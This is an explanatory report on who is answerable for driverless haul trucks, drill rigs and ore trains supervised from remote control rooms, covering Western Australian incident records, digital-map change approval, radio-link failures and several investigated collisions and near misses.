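# Who is answerable for driverless mining trucks, drills and trains supervised from a distance

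## Remote operations centres, the machines they run and the safety record

Driverless mining machines are haul trucks, drill rigs, ore trains and other heavy equipment that software steers with nobody on board. People in a control room, which may be at the edge of the pit or in a city a flight away, assign the machines their tasks, monitor them and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers began developing driverless trucks for open-pit mines in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008. According to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US workplace-safety research agency NIOSH, Australian mines accounted for 44% of the 183 installations of automated mining equipment worldwide by 2022.

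Companies automate to keep people away from dust, vibration, rockfalls and collisions, and to get more working hours out of expensive machines. Automation also divides the decisions a driver used to make among several people and companies. If a crewed truck turns into the path of another vehicle, an investigator can start with the driver, but a driverless truck's turn may trace back to a command from the control room, a road drawn earlier in the software, a water cart driver who misread a screen, or the company that wrote the code. Working out who is answerable starts with establishing who does which job.

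### The control room and the people on the ground

A remote operations centre is a control room away from the mine or railway, often in a distant city, from which people monitor and direct machines. The mining company Rio Tinto runs its iron ore operations in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region in the north of Western Australia, from a centre in Perth, the state capital. Rio Tinto put the distance at 1,500 kilometres when it celebrated the deployment of its driverless trains in 2019. Hundreds of its staff control machinery through the centre using live video, sensor readings and GPS positions, according to *WA Leads Way On Autonomous Vehicles*, an article from HVIA, Australia's heavy-vehicle industry association. Fortescue, another Pilbara iron ore miner, directs its driverless trucks from its own Perth centre, the Hive.

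Mines have typically put truck controllers on site at first and moved them to a city later. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the move can help with recruitment, because some people who would take a control-room job cannot or will not fly in and out of a remote camp.

The controller, the key person in the room, directs and monitors the driverless machines. On a truck fleet, the controller works alongside a builder, who sets up the trucks' work in the software. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average. Drill fleets are smaller. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper by Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), shows a single workstation that controls three rigs. Controllers also answer radio and telephone calls from the pit, handle requests to enter the driverless area, and write up by hand what happened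 on their shift, even though the software already records much of it.

Many people still work at the mine. Operators sit in the excavators that load the trucks, and drivers run the dozers, graders, water carts and light vehicles that share the roads with the trucks. Field officers check that the surveyed lines guiding the trucks are correct. Mechanics and electricians repair the machines, and mines need more specialists in sensors, networks and software than before. Anyone working on the ground or in a crewed vehicle near the driverless machines is called a field worker, and a mistake can still injure these workers.

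A controller can follow every truck on the site but has no direct information about the state of the road, while a grader driver can see the road but cannot follow every truck. Specialists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening around a machine, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that no single person at a driverless mine has all of it. Staff have to assemble it from their displays and from each other, mostly by talking, and this is harder when the controllers are in another city.

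### Remote control and supervision

Remote control and supervision are different jobs, though news reports tend to describe all of these machines as "remote controlled". In remote control, a person sits at a screen and operates the machine with joysticks or replica cab controls. In supervision, software operates the machine, and a person watches and intervenes when needed.

Many machines switch between remote control and autonomous operation. With one type of semi-autonomous bulldozer, which pushes waste rock off a coal seam, the operator assigns the dozer to a strip of ground and makes the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push by itself until it has finished the job or made 12 passes, at which point the operator has to reconnect with it. One person can supervise up to four dozers this way. At a mining congress in Brisbane, Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched somebody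 do this from the exhibition hall while the dozers worked in a coal mine 600 miles away. With underground loaders, a person fills the bucket by remote control, and the loader drives itself to the dump and back.

The difference between remote control and supervision matters for blame. A remote operator directs each movement of a machine, whereas a supervisor may quite properly be attending to something else. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a trainee supervising dozers was fault-finding on one when another reversed into an excavator.

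### What the machines do alone

A driverless haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. It is part of an autonomous haulage system, which also includes the central software, the radio network and the position displays inside crewed vehicles. The software assigns the truck a trip and clears a stretch of road ahead of it, called the permission line. The truck drives itself along that road, positions itself under the excavator's bucket, hauls and tips the load, and goes back for more. It brakes if its sensors detect an obstacle and stops if it loses radio contact. People have to lay out its roads in the software, close off areas where it should not go and refuel it. They also have to tell the system when a road is wet, because the truck cannot detect this before it slides. Its sensors do not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle. When the radio network drops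 out, someone may have to drive out and recover the truck by hand. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two workers came close to serious injury doing this.

An autonomous drill rig bores the pattern of holes that a crew later loads with explosives. It can drill and move to its next location unaided, and it keeps working through lunch breaks and shift changes. People set the boundary of the area it may move in and take over by remote control when required. Some control rooms have a copy of the drill's cab for this. One workstation uses a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons do different things in drilling, set-up and driving modes, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that an operator could easily press the right button in the wrong mode. Drills in underground mines depend more on people. Crews still change the drill bits and move the rigs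 between locations, and the software can fail in ground with cavities or clay. People then have to drill the difficult holes, but a supervisor in a control room does not hear the ground change as a driller in the cab would, and workers say that manual drilling skills have faded since automation arrived.

Driverless ore trains have a simpler job on a much larger scale. Rio Tinto's system, AutoHaul, runs trains 2.4 kilometres long between 16 mines and two ports, over 1,700 kilometres of track. An average return trip is about 800 kilometres and takes about 40 hours, including loading and dumping. The software drives the train and responds to speed restrictions and alarms. The human work is mostly monitoring by staff in Perth, who watch through cameras on the locomotives, and repairs by crews on the ground. Every public level crossing on the network also has cameras. Rio Tinto said in 2019 that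 AutoHaul removed the need for almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year, because nobody had to ferry drivers to and from trains in the middle of a journey. Any road accidents this prevents will not show up in statistics about trains.

### How many there are

The best independent count of driverless haul trucks, from the data company GlobalData and cited by HVIA, was 3,832 worldwide in July 2025. China had 2,090 in August 2025, and Australia had roughly 1,000. In 2022 a different firm counted 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, and forecast a little over 1,800 by the end of 2025. The actual number appears to have been more than double that forecast, though the two firms may not count the same things.

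Manufacturers' own counts are higher still. Komatsu, the Japanese manufacturer that sold the first commercial system in 2008, says it commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck in the largest size class in April 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The Chinese supplier EACON reported a total of more than 2,500 trucks that July in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, a figure that presumably comes from the company. These add up to more than 5,000 before counting the American manufacturer Caterpillar. The sum is not a reliable count of the world's working fleet, because "commissioned" and "automated"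 may include trucks that have since been retired.

Individual fleets are easier to pin down:

- Fortescue's Hive oversees more than 200 trucks.
- BHP's Goonyella coal mine in Queensland has 86.
- The Roy Hill iron ore mine in the Pilbara has 78 converted trucks, by the companies' own figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).
- The EACON project in Western Australia, at a gold mine, began day shifts in July 2026 with six.

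Figures for drills and trains are older. Rio Tinto had 26 autonomous drills in 2021 and runs about 50 driverless trains, according to Safe to Work's *What are the safety values of autonomous mining vehicles*.

### The 61 incidents

Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of the incidents that mines report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries for January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated machines, 53 with haul trucks and 8 with drill rigs. They looked for similar material in other countries but found that only Australian authorities had published anything detailed enough to use.

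| Machine | What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | A crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's permission line (7 of these ended in a collision) | 18 |
| Truck | Loss of traction, mostly on wet roads | 10 |
| Truck | Failure of a mechanical or electrical part | 10 |
| Truck | Incident while a person was driving the truck manually | 3 |
| Truck | Single cases, including a lightning strike and a smoking tyre | 6 |
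| Truck | No type given | 6 |
| Drill | Collision or near collision with another drill | 3 |
| Drill | Contact with an earth bank or trough | 2 |
| Drill | Smoke or fire | 2 |
| Drill | Collision with a light vehicle | 1 |

The six truck incidents in the "no type given" row are simply what remains after subtracting the described cases from 53.

In October 2018, an autonomous drill moving to a new drilling area hit a parked light vehicle. Nobody was hurt. The mine stopped the rest of its autonomous fleet while it tested the hazard detection systems. The published summary gives no reason why the drill's obstacle avoidance failed, and neither do the summaries of most other drill collisions.

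In by far the largest group of incidents, a crewed vehicle got in a truck's way. Field workers caused these in a narrow sense, because the truck was where the software had told it to go and the other vehicle was not supposed to be there. But the summaries are only a paragraph long, and a fuller investigation can reveal other causes. One of the seven collisions involved a water cart in 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* adds that the control room had directed the truck through an intersection that existed in the software but had no signs or markings on the ground. Some incidents happen even though every component works as intended. In 2018, for example, a worker restarted a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of another before the restarted truck's equipment had resumed broadcasting its position.

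The fleet grew enormously between 2010 and 2021, but the database has no figures for hours worked, so the count of 61 can't be converted into a rate. The database also includes only what mines had to report. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) collected 998 incidents with crewed and driverless trucks at a single Western Australian mine over the 2014 to 2018 financial years, which gives some idea of how many incidents are never reported to the regulator. Because the database covers only one state, it leaves out the Wilpinjong dozer incident and a collision at Goonyella, reported by Mining Monthly, in which a driverless truck hit an excavator after a lost radio link was restored.

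### Are driverless mines safer?

Pascoe and colleagues studied BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, which switched from crewed to driverless trucks during those years. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, citing the study, report that truck incidents fell from 590 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in the 2018 financial year, a drop of more than 90%.

The study's summary gives a much less favourable comparison. Over the whole period, Pascoe and colleagues found that crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866, which is about 11% lower. Both averages are higher than the 590 at which the decline starts, so either some of the years in between were far worse than the first, or the two calculations use different hours.

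In either case, the 90% drop is a poor measure of the effect of removing drivers. It compares Jimblebar with itself four years later, and the mine's records begin only in 2013. A new mine has new roads, crews and procedures, so its incident rate would probably have fallen somewhat with crewed trucks too. The 11% figure compares the two kinds of truck directly, but it may make the driverless ones look worse than they are, since it includes the period when the mine was still learning to run them. The change in the kind of incident is better established. With crewed trucks, the most common hazard was the driver's awareness. With driverless trucks, it was the condition of the road, including objects on it, and wet roads accounted for 27% of their incidents.

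Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so the figures may partly reflect other differences between Australian mines and the rest. Safety measures other than the software may also explain some of the difference. A mine that introduces driverless trucks also restricts who may enter the area and puts position displays in the crewed vehicles that do, and a mine with drivers could adopt both measures.

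One bias can instead make driverless trucks look worse by comparison, because they record what happens around them and drivers do not always report their own near misses. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. The driver told nobody, and the incident was found in the truck's replay data. If that is typical, crewed sites miss more of their near misses than driverless ones do, and the real gap is wider than the reported one. A tenfold improvement still seems like a lot to claim from one company's slide. Driverless trucks probably do have fewer collisions, and they certainly remove the risk of injury to a driver in the cab.

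Few figures are available from after 2021, and companies supplied most of them. BHP said in October 2022 that events with the potential to kill had fallen by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, and that Jimblebar's autonomous trucks had 75% fewer collision incidents than BHP's non-autonomous mines. It credited automation and a separate anti-collision programme for vehicles with part of the 65% fall.

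*A Global Perspective on Automation Experience in Mining*, a set of conference slides by Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2024), reports 83 Western Australian incidents over five years, with no injuries. This does not match the 61 over more than eleven years, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not explain the difference. They attribute all 83 to terrain or to crewed and driverless machines getting in each other's way, which cannot be right because the list includes a lightning strike. They also report that none of about 91,000 US mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 was due to automation, but this is weak evidence of safety because American mines had adopted little automation by then.

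The regulator, WorkSafe WA, still publishes monthly incident summaries, and the series had reached June 2026. Its *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) describes traffic management as a critical risk in the state's mines. It sorts the incidents under light vehicles, haulage vehicles and road trains, mobile plant, and site traffic management, with no heading that separates driverless trucks from those with drivers.

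## How the digital map of a mine is changed, and who approves the change

A driverless truck can travel only on roads that somebody has laid out in the central software, and the roads of an open-pit mine change as the digging moves. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), the state's current code of practice on mine traffic, divides haul roads by how long they last. Primary roads may last for the life of the mine, and secondary roads last from a few weeks to a few months. Temporary roads, which lead to the faces where excavators load and the dumps where trucks tip, last a few weeks at most. Crews frequently build and remove these roads, which are usually of a lower standard than the others. The map therefore changes fastest where driverless trucks work closest to people in excavators and dozers.

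Most changes to a mine's digital map are routine, but a mistake in one can send a truck into the path of a driver who has no reason to expect it, even though the truck follows its route exactly. To establish who is answerable, an investigator has to find out who drew the route and who was supposed to check it against the actual ground.

### From a surveyed road to a permission line

Each route starts with a survey. Staff lay the road out in the software, field officers at the mine check that the surveyed lines are right, and someone releases the road for use. The software can send trucks along the road only after it is released.

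The software then assigns the truck a trip, though a controller can also direct the truck. As the truck drives, the software extends the truck's permission line along the route.

The position displays in crewed vehicles show these lines, so a driver coming to an intersection can see which way an approaching truck will turn. Each crewed vehicle also transmits its position, and the system projects a safety bubble around it that driverless trucks must not enter. If the bubble crosses a truck's lane, the truck brakes.

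The screens help only if drivers read them correctly and in time, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues collected several cases in which they did not. In January 2015, the driver of a light vehicle approaching an intersection could not find a truck's permission line on the screen and zoomed out to look for it. The truck's headlights then turned towards the light vehicle, and the two stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. A month earlier, a driver had been concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats when the vehicle's bubble crossed a truck's lane. The gap was about 4 metres. One night in June 2019, a light tower was blocking a water cart driver's view of an intersection, so the driver checked the map, misread a truck's position and stopped 3 metres from it.

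The drivers misread things or lost track of them, but other people had decided to rely on a screen in these situations and to mount one between the seats, out of the driver's field of view. A screen also shows only what is in the software, so a driver cannot learn from it that an intersection on the map has no signs, or that the cones outside mark a different boundary from the one on the display.

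### New trips and new roads

A truck's route can change because the software gives it a different trip, or because a person alters the map.

When a truck is sent on a different trip, it uses roads that the mine has already released. The software proposes and starts the trip, and nobody inspects the road first. The trip's safety depends on the check somebody made before the release and on what field workers have reported since. The records left afterwards are the truck's replay data and the shift report, in which controllers have to justify what they did.

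A truck can complete a trip without anybody deciding anything about it. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, quotes the international standard on this point. In autonomous mode, a machine performs all its safety-critical functions without interaction from an operator, though a person may still supply the destination. When software supplies the destination too, the most recent human decisions may be about the map and the limits on the software's choices.

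At Jimblebar, Pascoe and colleagues found that controllers had to tip a truck's load remotely when its assignment failed. The controller had to check the lights at the tipping point before overriding the truck, but some trucks still tipped when the light was red.

A wrong edit to a road, a closed zone or a drill's boundary can do more damage than a mistake on a single trip, because every machine in the area will follow it. Much of this editing falls to the builder. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that the work needs sustained concentration and that routine requests to enter the driverless area keep interrupting it. This seems a poor arrangement, since a slip can put a road in the wrong place.

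The best-known Australian guidance on approving changes to a mine's digital map is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice developed by mine operators, manufacturers and officials from the state's mining regulator. Under the code, a mine should approve a change to the system's design or configuration before it takes effect, then review and test it afterwards. The mine should control who can make changes and when, and keep a log of changes to the control system, its settings and operating practices. The code does not specify who must approve a new road. Mine operators and system suppliers have to agree their roles between them.

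The code's appendix of possible risks includes an intersection that exists in the software but not on the ground, and an outdated survey plan. The department also warns mines to record any changes to a work area before switching it between crewed and driverless operation.

However, the code does not apply to remote operations centres. That may not have mattered much while controllers worked at the mine, but a builder may now be editing a map from a centre in Perth. The builder's employer still has a general duty of care, but the code's specific advice about approvals and logs does not cover that work.

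Under Western Australia's 2026 traffic code, which is mainly about ordinary vehicles, the site senior executive should approve the mine's overall traffic management plan. Every mine must also have a process for managing changes to its traffic arrangements, because many mining incidents have resulted from such changes, according to the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety. The process must distinguish levels of change, such as minor and major, and cover risk assessment and how the mine will tell people. Supervisors must inspect the workplace regularly and document what they find. At the end of a shift, the outgoing supervisor must give the next one a written report on the state of the workings, which the new supervisor must pass on to the crew.

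Each mine decides which changes count as minor and which as major, and the distinction probably matters most for driverless trucks. A turning loop on the pit floor may be gone in a fortnight, so it looks minor, and a mine could reasonably give it a lighter check than a new ramp. That might be fine with crewed trucks, whose drivers can see the layout and talk to each other, but for a driverless truck the loop is as much a road as the ramp is. In New South Wales, the regulator expects mines to apply change management to all aspects of a machine's operation, both hardware and software, and the state's regulations require mines to review their safety controls before making a change.

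The shift report also has a weakness, since it may not reach a controller in another city. It goes from one supervisor to the next and then to the people who work under that supervisor, and the controller may work under someone else. A mine that wants the controller to receive the report will have to arrange it.

Field workers change the map as well. Where people are working near an excavator or dump, someone in a light vehicle may have to lock the area in the software so that driverless trucks stay out. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks stayed out of locked areas but drove into areas where someone had forgotten the lock or had not engaged the button properly. No approval procedure catches this mistake, because there is no change to approve. Somebody could find it in a change log only by comparing the log with where people were working at the time.

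### The turning loop at Jimblebar

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a crewed water cart collided on the night shift at BHP's Jimblebar mine. *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, report no. 226 from the regulator WorkSafe WA, describes the sequence of events.

The truck was hauling waste rock. The controller directed it to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop, which would bring it into position under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, and tried to swerve clear on realising that it was turning. The truck detected the cart in its path, but it was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid the collision. The water cart driver had minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

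The controller sent the truck onto a loop that somebody had released in the software, and the truck turned there. The intersection was not visible on the ground because nobody had put up signs or markings, and nobody had told the drivers what the loop was for. WorkSafe WA lists both failures among the direct causes, and the mine's inadequate process for planning and assigning roads as a contributing cause.

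The approval failed when somebody released the loop before the ground was ready. The report does not identify that person or describe any approval they had sought. A builder may have released the loop expecting a field crew to mark it, or the mine may have had no rule about which came first. Different people would be answerable in each case. A builder who ignored a rule is partly responsible, but if the builder followed a bad rule, a more careful colleague would have done the same.

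WorkSafe WA also lists the driver's awareness as a contributing cause. The water cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, and the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was heading. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues take this as a sign that the driver lost situation awareness, and they stress the importance of the screen's design. But whether the driver had a fair chance to notice the turn depends on how long the screen had shown it, which the regulator's account does not include. If the permission line had curved across the cart's path for half a minute, the driver should have noticed. If it appeared only a few seconds before the turn, the driver would have had to look at the screen just when they most needed to watch the road.

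In either case, the driver was the last person who could have prevented the collision and the one with the least information. A mine could close this gap by keeping every new road locked in the software until a field officer, standing at the intersection, confirms that the markings are up and the crews know about the road. This would add some time to each new loop, and mines build a lot of them, but it would also record who approved each release.

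### The drill with the wrong boundary

The second case, in May 2018, occurred at another stage of the mining process. A limit was in the right place on the ground but in the wrong place in the software, whereas at Jimblebar the software contained an intersection that was missing from the ground.

An autonomous drill needed to move to a different part of its drill pattern, and somebody updated its boundary to let it through. According to the regulator's summary, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, the drill then crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers nearby saw it behind the crewed drill and called the control room, and the controller stopped it about 15 metres away. Nobody was hurt. The investigation found that the updated boundary was incorrect.

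The US patent *System for, and method of, controlling operation of a vehicle* (McHugh, Nettleton and Oppolzer, 2020) describes how a boundary of this kind can work. The system holds a perimeter around the area where an autonomous vehicle may operate, and a person can monitor the vehicle's position against it through an interface. There is no evidence that the drill in the 2018 incident used this design, but any system that checks a machine's position against a boundary somebody entered has the same weakness. If the boundary is wrong, the machine can be in the wrong place without the software flagging it.

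The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists a breach of the designated area due to a system malfunction as an example of an incident mines must report. In this case, the software probably recorded neither a breach by the drill nor a malfunction, so a mine that relied on system alarms to find incidents might never have learned of it. The regulator heard about it because the workers at the cones noticed.

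Burgess-Limerick and colleagues correctly classify the incident as an input error, but that explanation is incomplete. People will always enter some boundaries wrongly, so the mine also needs to explain why nobody compared the new boundary with the cones before the drill began to move. The published summary mentions no such check. A supervisor or a member of the drill crew could have made one by standing at the edge of the pattern with a copy of the updated map.

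The rescue also depended on the drill moving slowly enough for workers to notice that it was in the wrong place and reach the control room. A haul truck at 40 km/h covers 15 metres in less than a second and a half, so a call to the control room would come too late to stop a truck with the same error in its map.

### Software that changes the plan

Software already chooses trips, but it is unclear whether any mine lets it change roads, speeds or production plans without a person's approval. *Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes haulage as moving beyond driverless trucks to coordinated fleets, and says the challenge is to prove that autonomy can work at commercial scale. *Breaking down silos* (Gonzalez, 2026) suggests that the next step may be coordinating trucks, drills and drones. Such coordination sounds more like an ambition than an established practice, but these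 sources are weak evidence either way.

The existing approval rules would cover some of what such software might do. An optimiser that picks the quickest of several released roads is doing what dispatch software does now. Opening a new road, raising a speed limit or moving a drill's boundary are the kinds of change that a mine should approve in advance under the 2015 code, whether a person or a program proposes them. A mine could still let the program make edits by itself. The change log would then show an edit by the software, and the person to ask about it would be whoever granted the permission and set its limits.

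Changes to the production plan are harder to control, because software can make large ones without changing the map. Under Western Australia's traffic code, mines should classify and design roads partly by how often vehicles use them and how heavy the loads are. Suppose drivers of crewed vehicles expect a truck every ten minutes on a temporary road near one excavator, and the software raises output by sending far more. Every trip uses a released road, so checking trips one at a time would not reveal a problem. But the road now carries more traffic than it was designed for, and the drivers meet trucks more often than they expect.

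A limit on trucks per hour on each road would catch this, but a list of open roads would not. Someone would have to set the limit, and someone would have to refuse when the production team asked to raise it. The NSW Resources Regulator warned in 2020 that the temptation to broaden the use of autonomous machines without proper risk management would weaken existing controls. The warning was about machines, but it applies equally to the limits on the software that directs them, which a mine could loosen a little at a time without any single change looking major.

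## What a machine does when the radio link fails

A driverless truck receives its roads, permission lines and trip assignments by radio, along with any stop command from a controller. A radio network is hard to keep running in an open pit because the walls move, crews have to shift the antennas as the digging advances, and trucks pass from one antenna's coverage to the next as they drive. When the link drops, the truck has to stop on its own, and then a person or a system has to get it moving again. The stop itself causes some trouble, but the worst published cases happened afterwards, when people were wrong about why a truck had stopped or when it could start again.

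### From a missed message to a stopped truck

In the usual design, the truck and the central system exchange short messages at regular intervals, and each message the truck receives resets a countdown in its computer. If the countdown (the timeout) runs out, the truck brakes to a stop. It needs no outside command to do this, so it stops even if nobody has noticed the outage.

A long timeout lets a truck keep moving after it loses contact, while a very short one stops it for harmless gaps in the signal. At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres a second, so with a five-second timeout it travels 56 metres before it begins to brake, and nobody can stop it remotely in that time. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code advises mines to consider message delays, lost data and the time a machine needs to switch between wireless cells. If switching takes longer than the timeout, trucks will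 stop at the edge of every cell. Those stops carry a risk too, as Pascoe and colleagues found at Jimblebar, where losing the network stopped trucks immediately and often sent them out of their lanes.

Engineers can measure how a machine behaves after an outage. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) describes field tests of a much smaller machine, a driverless truck that follows a crewed one and carries a crash cushion to protect road crews. Two radios connected the vehicles. One test cut a single radio to check how well the truck kept its lane and whether the operator's screen showed the fault. Another cut both, which the testers expected to trigger an emergency stop. They planned to record how long the truck took to start stopping after it lost the link, and how far it travelled before it stood still. An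 investigator would want the same two figures for any haul truck that hit something during an outage.

ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous mining machines, requires a machine to stay safe after any communications failure, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Under the Western Australian code, a driverless operation should also be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when it loses contact with its main control system.

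A truck that has stopped is not necessarily safe to approach. In exception mode, it has stopped because of a detected problem, such as another vehicle's safety bubble lying across its lane, and it drives off by itself once the problem clears. In suspended mode, it stays put and people may walk up to it. Lights on the truck show which mode it is in. Exception mode suits ordinary traffic because bubbles cross lanes all the time, and the fleet would hardly move if a controller had to release every truck by hand. But anyone who mistakes a truck in exception mode for a suspended one is in danger.

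### Why a distant controller cannot be the last barrier

A truck's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay between the hazard appearing and the brakes taking hold, and a is the rate at which it slows. The figures in the table are for a truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) and braking at 2 metres per second squared.

| Delay | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
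|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 m | 31 m | 42 m |
| 3 seconds | 33 m | 31 m | 64 m |
| 10 seconds | 111 m | 31 m | 142 m |

The assumed braking rate is cautious for a good road. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety suggests a friction factor of 0.47 for good, dry conditions, which gives about 4.6 metres per second squared and shortens the braking distance to 13 metres. On a wet ramp with a friction factor of 0.2 and a downhill slope of 10%, the department's formula gives 63 metres for braking alone. In the department's own example, a vehicle at 40 km/h with a two-second delay travels 22.2 metres of a 50-metre gap before it starts to slow. That leaves 27.8 metres, which is enough on the good road but not at the braking rate in the table.

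A controller in Perth adds further delay, because the truck's data has to reach the centre and appear on a screen, and the controller has to notice the right truck, work out what is wrong and send a command back. The 1,500 kilometres account for little of this. A signal in optical fibre makes the round trip in about 15 milliseconds, and the truck moves less than 20 centimetres in that time. Nearly all of the delay comes from the person, so a controller at the edge of the pit would hardly do better.

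During an outage, controllers' commands do not reach the machine. Controllers can prevent collisions when they have minutes to spare, by closing a road before rain or holding trucks back from a work area. In the last few seconds before a collision, only the truck's own sensors and brakes, or the other driver, can help. The truck can still react too late, as it did in the 2014 water cart collision at Jimblebar.

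This arithmetic also matters when assigning blame. Suppose an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead of a truck travelling at 40 km/h. At the table's braking rate, the truck needs 31 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds for everything that must happen before the brakes take hold. No controller could have prevented that collision, so an investigator should do this calculation before faulting a controller for reacting slowly.

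### The boarding near miss of December 2019

Two workers went to board two stopped trucks at an open pit in Western Australia, and both trucks drove off. Haight and Burgess-Limerick date the incident to 29 December 2019. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, describes what led up to it.

A trailer providing the haulage system's wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff thought this was the standard response to a lost link and sent two workers to recover the trucks manually. They also believed that the crewed vehicles nearby had lost their links and that no truck in the area could resume by itself, so someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there. DMIRS does not explain exactly what deactivating involved, but it removed the vehicles' safety bubble from the system.

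The belief about the crewed vehicles was right, but the two trucks had never lost contact. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their links. The system presumably keeps a bubble around a crewed vehicle that has lost its link, because it no longer receives the vehicle's position, and this bubble was holding the trucks in exception mode.

As the workers went to board the trucks, somebody deactivated the last silent vehicle. With nothing blocking them, the trucks resumed their last command and sounded two blasts of the horn, the signal for moving forward. One worker got into one truck's cab, braked and switched to manual control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

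| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who sent the workers out | The trucks had lost their radio link | The trucks had a working link and had stopped for vehicles that did not |
| Staff who ordered the deactivation | No driverless truck in the area could resume | Both trucks could resume as soon as the bubble went |
| The two workers | Apparently, that the trucks would stay put | Both trucks were in exception mode, and their lights showed it |

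Staff had overridden the safety bubble, which was meant to protect the light vehicles and protected the workers only incidentally. The trucks could not detect a person about to board, so once the bubble was gone, nothing in the software made them wait. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that every system worked as its designers intended.

DMIRS lists the workers' actions first among the direct causes. They tried to board trucks that were not under their control and did not identify which mode the trucks were in. The contributory causes have more to do with the mine. Staff were unclear about what trucks do in each mode, the network had little backup, and the system let people override critical safety controls. Earlier communication problems may also have made the workers less alert to danger. They should have checked the lights, but their colleagues had sent them to recover trucks that everyone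 believed were offline.

The person who deactivated the last vehicle restarted two trucks without sending a command to either, and probably without realising it. A rule in the Canadian province of British Columbia seems to fit this case. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that anyone there who enters commands or information into an autonomous system must do so in a way that ensures the equipment operates safely, and the province's guideline specifically includes people who restart stopped machines. Under that rule, the person who deactivated the vehicle would have had to answer for what the trucks did next. Whether that would be fair depends on what the screen showed. If it showed two trucks waiting for the bubble to clear, the person had a chance to foresee the restart. If it showed only a list of offline vehicles, much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen and the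 procedure. DMIRS does not describe the screen or identify the person.

### Christmas Creek and Goonyella

On 11 February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in the Pilbara, a driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked one. Its back corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. The cab was empty. The subtitle of *Not so autonomous* attributes the crash to a Wi-Fi outage, but an outage by itself should have kept the truck still.

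According to a fuller press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the reversing truck stopped when it lost communications. When the Wi-Fi came back, its laser sensors detected the truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed. The published accounts do not make clear whether the software stopped treating the parked truck as an obstacle or a person cleared the obstacle and sent the truck on.

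Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*), but Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly an error of some kind involving communications between the truck and the control room. Both could be right, depending on what "the autonomous system" means. Under the 2015 code, the supplier specifies what the mine's communications equipment must do, and the mine checks that its radios, servers and Wi-Fi meet the specification. If the term means the supplier's software, Gaines's statement could be true even if the mine's network failed or a controller made a mistake. If it means everything used to move a truck without a driver, her statement is hard to accept.

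Regulators have not published enough to decide the matter. AMSJ reported that the department would review Fortescue's investigation before deciding on further action. The following month, the department's director of mines safety, Andrew Chaplyn, was still discussing the outcome with the company. He also said that controllers on site and in Perth direct these trucks and that verifying local conditions was critical, according to ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. His comments may point to a controller's decision, but he was also discussing a collision on a wet road at Jimblebar.

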